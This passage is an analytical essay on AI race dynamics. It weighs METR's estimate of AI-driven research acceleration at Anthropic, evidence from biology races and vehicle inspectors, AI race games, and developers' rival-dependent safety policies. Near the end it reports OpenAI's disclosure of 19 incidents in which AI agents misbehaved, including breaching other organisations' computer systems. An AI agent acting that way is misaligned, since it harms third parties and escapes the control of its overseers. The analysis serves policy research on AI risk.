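The case for preventing a runaway leader is stronger if AI is already speeding up one developer's research more than its rivals'. The most detailed evidence on any developer comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

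METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The main published measure, an index of test scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

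METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that means AI accounted for four-fifths of the extra speed, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times its old pace.

Employees' own estimates were much higher. Those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, but their results don't contradict its estimate. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would go about twice as fast.

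The doubling could still be an overestimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make 2026 look faster by comparison. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does much worse at real work than tests suggest. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from test scores to fully automated research, though Naam used little or no data from Anthropic.

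Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and outsiders can't check its reasoning. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This suggests Anthropic believes it knows something its rivals don't, though a company has reason to keep its methods secret even if competitors have worked out most of them.

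The assessment compares Anthropic only with its own past, so it can't show whether the company's lead is growing. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests that at least one rival has sped up too. It measures how well OpenAI's models predict the next piece of text after only their initial training, and they improved much faster in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

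These figures can't show which company is ahead. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that other developers haven't published comparable results. Scores also depend on the training data and on how a model splits text into pieces. Comparing released models doesn't show who is ahead either, because the acceleration at Anthropic is clearest in its unreleased models.

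Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its rival when its pace of progress doubles. The gap a year later depends on whether and when the rival speeds up too:

| When the rival's pace doubles | Gap after a year, in progress at the old pace | Time the rival needs to cover that gap |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18 months | 18 months |
| Six months after the leader's | 12 months | 6 months |
| At the same time | 6 months | 3 months |

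If all the leading developers speed up together, none of them gets far ahead of the others, which weakens the case for a national project to stop a runaway leader. Developers that can't afford enough computing to run large numbers of AI researchers could still fall far behind. That would leave a few leaders with similar abilities and a growing lead over everyone else. A government that controlled their chips or offices could then merge them into one project very quickly.

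Faster progress for everyone wouldn't necessarily make an attack harder. If AI halved the lag, the attack time and the defence time in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the same AI would win, but people would have half as long to intervene. Safety researchers would also have to work twice as fast to keep up. And a developer that paused alone would fall further behind. A wait of 60 to 90 days, like the one Amodei proposed in November, would set it back as much as a wait of four to six months used to.

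## What measured behaviour shows so far

In the race models, rivals affect how careful a developer is, but only evidence can show whether this happens in practice. Comparing years with few developers to years with many isn't enough, because a larger prize can attract more developers and also make each one hastier.

Polborn's model shows how misleading that comparison could be. Suppose two developers race for a prize worth half as much to them as avoiding a catastrophe (π = 0.5, α = 1). The chance of catastrophe is 9.1%. If the prize then grows sixfold and three more developers join, the chance rises to 23.1%. With the larger prize, it would also be 23.1% with only the original two, so the three newcomers add nothing to the risk. An observer would still see danger rising with the number of developers. If the three had joined without any change in the prize, the chance would have fallen to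 6.8%.

A good test therefore needs the number of rivals to change for some reason other than the prize, or a comparison group that does similar work without competing for the prize. Nobody has found either for AI developers, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

### Races between biologists

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how well each shape fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used these scores in *Race to the Bottom* (2025) to test whether competition makes research worse.

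Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each of 20,434 protein structures was likely to attract, using facts known before work on it began, such as which organism the protein came from. They then compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of this estimate, with unpromising ones at the 10th. Teams working on promising proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race. They also finished two and a half months sooner, and the quality of their structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Quality showed the same pattern among structures by the same lead scientist, so careless scientists choosing promising proteins can't explain it.

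Promising proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein used a comparison group of government-funded teams whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams had little reason to race, and published papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more promising, but by less. The difference between the two groups was 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition. Their explanation assumes that promising proteins are harder by the same amount for both groups. The figure could also be too low, since the government-funded teams may have competed a little.

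Hill and Stein avoided the problem of the prize more directly with a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told each, at random, that a rival team almost certainly was or wasn't working on it too. Those told they had a rival expected to spend 11 months on the project, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six kinds of check. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers. Respondents may have understated how many checks they would skip, because few scientists like to admit to careless work.

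AI development resembles this in some important ways. Being first is valuable, teams can't see their rivals' unpublished progress, and extra time can improve the result. But the study provides little evidence about the effect of rivals beyond the first. Hill and Stein recorded whether a structure was in a race, and their survey compared having a likely rival with having none. We therefore can't infer from the results whether a sixth AI developer makes the other five more careless.

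The damage was also mostly repairable, since later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, typically for $120,000 each. An AI developer that skips a test might not be able to repair the damage afterwards.

### Vehicle inspectors in New York and Chile

Researchers have counted competitors more directly among the private firms that test vehicles for excessive pollution. Drivers pay for the test and usually want to pass, so a station can attract customers by passing dirty cars, even though other people breathe the exhaust.

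*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations couldn't compete by charging less. For each station, the study counted the other stations within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and examined whether similar cars passed more often at stations with more competitors nearby.

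| Inspections | Change in pass rate for each extra station nearby |
|---|---|
| All | +0.09 percentage points |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000, whose tests were easier to fake | +0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About zero |
| At stations open for more than a year | +0.07 points |
| At stations in their first year | +0.29 points |
| Luxury cars, whose owners switch stations less | No significant change |

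These effects are small, but only about 7% of cars failed. With each extra rival, stations passed roughly one in 80 of the cars they would otherwise have failed.

Stations don't choose their locations at random, so cars in areas with many stations might have been cleaner in ways the data didn't capture. The comparison group was 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when more stations were nearby. The difference between older and newer cars also points to cheating, because the effect appeared where faking a test was easiest.

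New stations responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones did. This is a reason to consider which firms enter an industry as well as how many. A new AI developer might likewise take more risks to win its first customers, though it could also be more cautious because one scandal would ruin it.

Each additional rival had a smaller effect as the number of rivals grew. The estimated pass rate rose up to about the sixth rival, but the data were too sparse to show what happened after that.

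Chile provides a better test because the government decides how many inspection firms each area has. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) compares 13 local markets where the government let in additional firms between 2015 and 2024 with markets that got no new firm. It follows the same cars at the same stations before and after a rival arrived. At existing stations, the share of older cars that passed the emissions test rose from about 90% to 95%, so the rejection rate roughly halved.

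Nearly all of this change came when a market went from one firm to two. Further firms had much smaller effects, and there was some sign that beyond a certain number, additional firms might make inspectors stricter. Air pollution also rose, by about 20% where a new firm arrived, but that estimate is imprecise and was no longer statistically significant after two years.

The government usually added firms because the number of vehicles was growing, so this test can't fully separate the effect of more firms from the effect of a more valuable market. Following the same cars helps with this problem, since a growing market doesn't make an old car cleaner. The estimates were also smaller and noisier when Barahona and colleagues didn't allow each station its own long-term trend.

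The Chilean results may explain why the effect in New York was so small. A station with no rival within two blocks could easily have one three blocks away, so hardly any of the New York comparisons were between one firm and two. When Barahona and colleagues used a similar method in Santiago, where many firms compete, they also found almost no effect. The first few rivals may already have caused most of the harm, so a small effect from adding one more doesn't show that competition is harmless.

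If AI developers behaved like these inspectors, cutting their number from six to five would achieve little, and most of the benefit would come from having only one. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each inspection market to a single firm. But a government can take an inspection contract away from a firm that abuses it, which would be much harder with a developer that had a decisive lead in AI.

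The comparison is also loose because inspectors don't build anything. Their customers want them to ignore a danger, whereas most customers of an AI company would prefer its models to be safe. The inspectors are more like the outside evaluators who test AI models. If developers could choose among many competing evaluators, each evaluator would have a reason to be lenient, and adding more of them might make testing worse.

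### Games and experiments about AI

Researchers could change the number of players directly in simulated AI races. The largest set of games comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which teams act as governments and technology companies developing AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

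In the standard design, two teams played states and two played companies. Companies almost always raced when all research was public. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority in private. Teams usually split into American and Chinese blocs, and the losing side sometimes attacked to stop the other from deploying its most advanced AI. Good outcomes almost always required the teams to cooperate.

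The games weren't designed to test the effect of the number of developers, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't compare outcomes by the number of teams. Their most relevant remark is that, in early, unstructured games that included other kinds of actor, those that could neither do advanced AI research nor govern the companies doing it had little influence on the outcome. This fits the idea that only serious competitors should count, but it is an impression from a few trial games.

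The rules also build in one effect of the number of developers. Several teams often completed the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each then rolled dice separately to see whether its system was safe, and a single failure meant a bad ending for everyone. Each additional team that finished therefore added another chance of disaster, whatever the players did. The rule may be sensible, but the disasters it produced can't be evidence for it.

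The games are weak evidence about behaviour for other reasons too. The facilitators helped design the game, decided the outcomes of many of the players' actions, and then reported what they had seen. They filled in a record of events for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI or its risks, or were training to. The games are more useful for identifying what might go wrong, such as stolen models or a broken agreement, than for estimating how often it would.

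Fernández Domingos and Han ran a much more controlled experiment, with over 300 people playing in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback, and the chance of this rose with the share of their choices that had been unsafe.

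The experiment set the highest possible chance of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. Players took risks just as often at 90% as at 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The rival's behaviour mattered more. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. This finding was exploratory too.

The experiment always had two players, so it can't show what effect a third would have. The setback hurt only the player that had taken the risks, whereas the race models mainly deal with a disaster that hurts everyone.

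The effect of the number of competitors may depend on which rival people copy. If they copy the most reckless one, a larger group should be more dangerous because it is more likely to include someone reckless. Adding similar players should make little difference if people copy the typical rival instead. Researchers could test this by running the same race with two, three and five players and a setback that everyone shares. They would need to decide whether to keep the total prize fixed or raise it with each added player, to avoid confusing the effect of more rivals with the effect of different rewards.

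In experiments on collusion that varied the number of players, larger groups showed less restraint when they couldn't talk, but the players risked only money. Historical studies of war also compare different numbers of powers, but their results conflict. None of this research measures how the number of frontier AI developers affects safety.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Two leading developers have written into their safety policies that their precautions may depend on what other developers do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised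 to remain more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar provision in October 2024. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

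Under these clauses, the number of developers could affect safety, because one careless rival is enough to trigger them. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 34% with four rivals and 61% with nine. The increase would be smaller if the rivals followed the same laws or copied one another's precautions.

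A policy clause that lets a company lower its safeguards doesn't show that the company has lowered them, or that it would have kept them if it had no rivals. These policies are good evidence that developers consider their competitors when setting precautions, but much weaker evidence of how much competitors affect those precautions. They also deal more with what the least careful rival does than with how many rivals there are.

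Testing time is closer to actual behaviour. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that some testers had only days to examine new models, whereas OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Competition had grown in between, and several people told the newspaper that this was a cause. But OpenAI was also releasing models more often and had automated more of its tests, and the potential rewards had grown too. This change at one company therefore doesn't show how much effect the extra rivals had.

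### Different behaviour with the same number of rivals

At any given time, the leading developers all compete in the same field, but they take different precautions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, had a panel of experts grade seven developers for its *AI Safety Index* in July 2025. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. xAI and Meta each got a D, while Zhipu and DeepSeek failed.

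The number of developers can't explain these differences, because it was the same for all seven companies. They must have other causes, such as a company's leaders, customers, finances or the laws it faces. Some of the differences may also reflect how much each company published, since the panel relied heavily on public information.

N could still have an effect. Competition might lower every developer's precautions by the same amount, which would leave their order unchanged, and comparing developers at one moment wouldn't reveal it. But the grades do show that developers can differ a lot at the same N, so a forecast based only on the number of developers would miss much of what matters.

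A developer that is far behind may also feel more pressure than the leader in the same field. The lowest grades went mostly to companies that were behind, which fits the finding that players who fall behind take more risks. But these companies may also have smaller safety teams, and Meta had far more computing power than most of its competitors.

Companies in a crowded field evidently still have some freedom to be careful, though perhaps less than they would otherwise have. Developers made different decisions in 2026 about releasing models that find security flaws, and Anthropic chose to delay a training run without waiting for its rivals.

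### Repeated failures at one developer

A single developer can also have serious failures repeatedly. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had misbehaved. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The cases included breaches of other organisations' computer systems.

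The count can't be used to rank OpenAI against its rivals, because a company that looks harder for failures and publishes more of them will seem worse than one that doesn't publish them. It also doesn't show what caused the failures. Competition may have led OpenAI to deploy agents too early, or the same failures might have happened at a company with no rivals.

The cases show a weakness in treating each developer as one chance of failure. A developer may run thousands of agents, each of which could do something dangerous, and it can repeat a mistake until it finds the cause. If failures depend mainly on the number of agents, merging five developers into one that runs the same total number would leave the expected number of failures unchanged. The merged company could have fewer failures if it applied each lesson to all its agents at once, or more if all its agents shared a flaw that only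 some had before.
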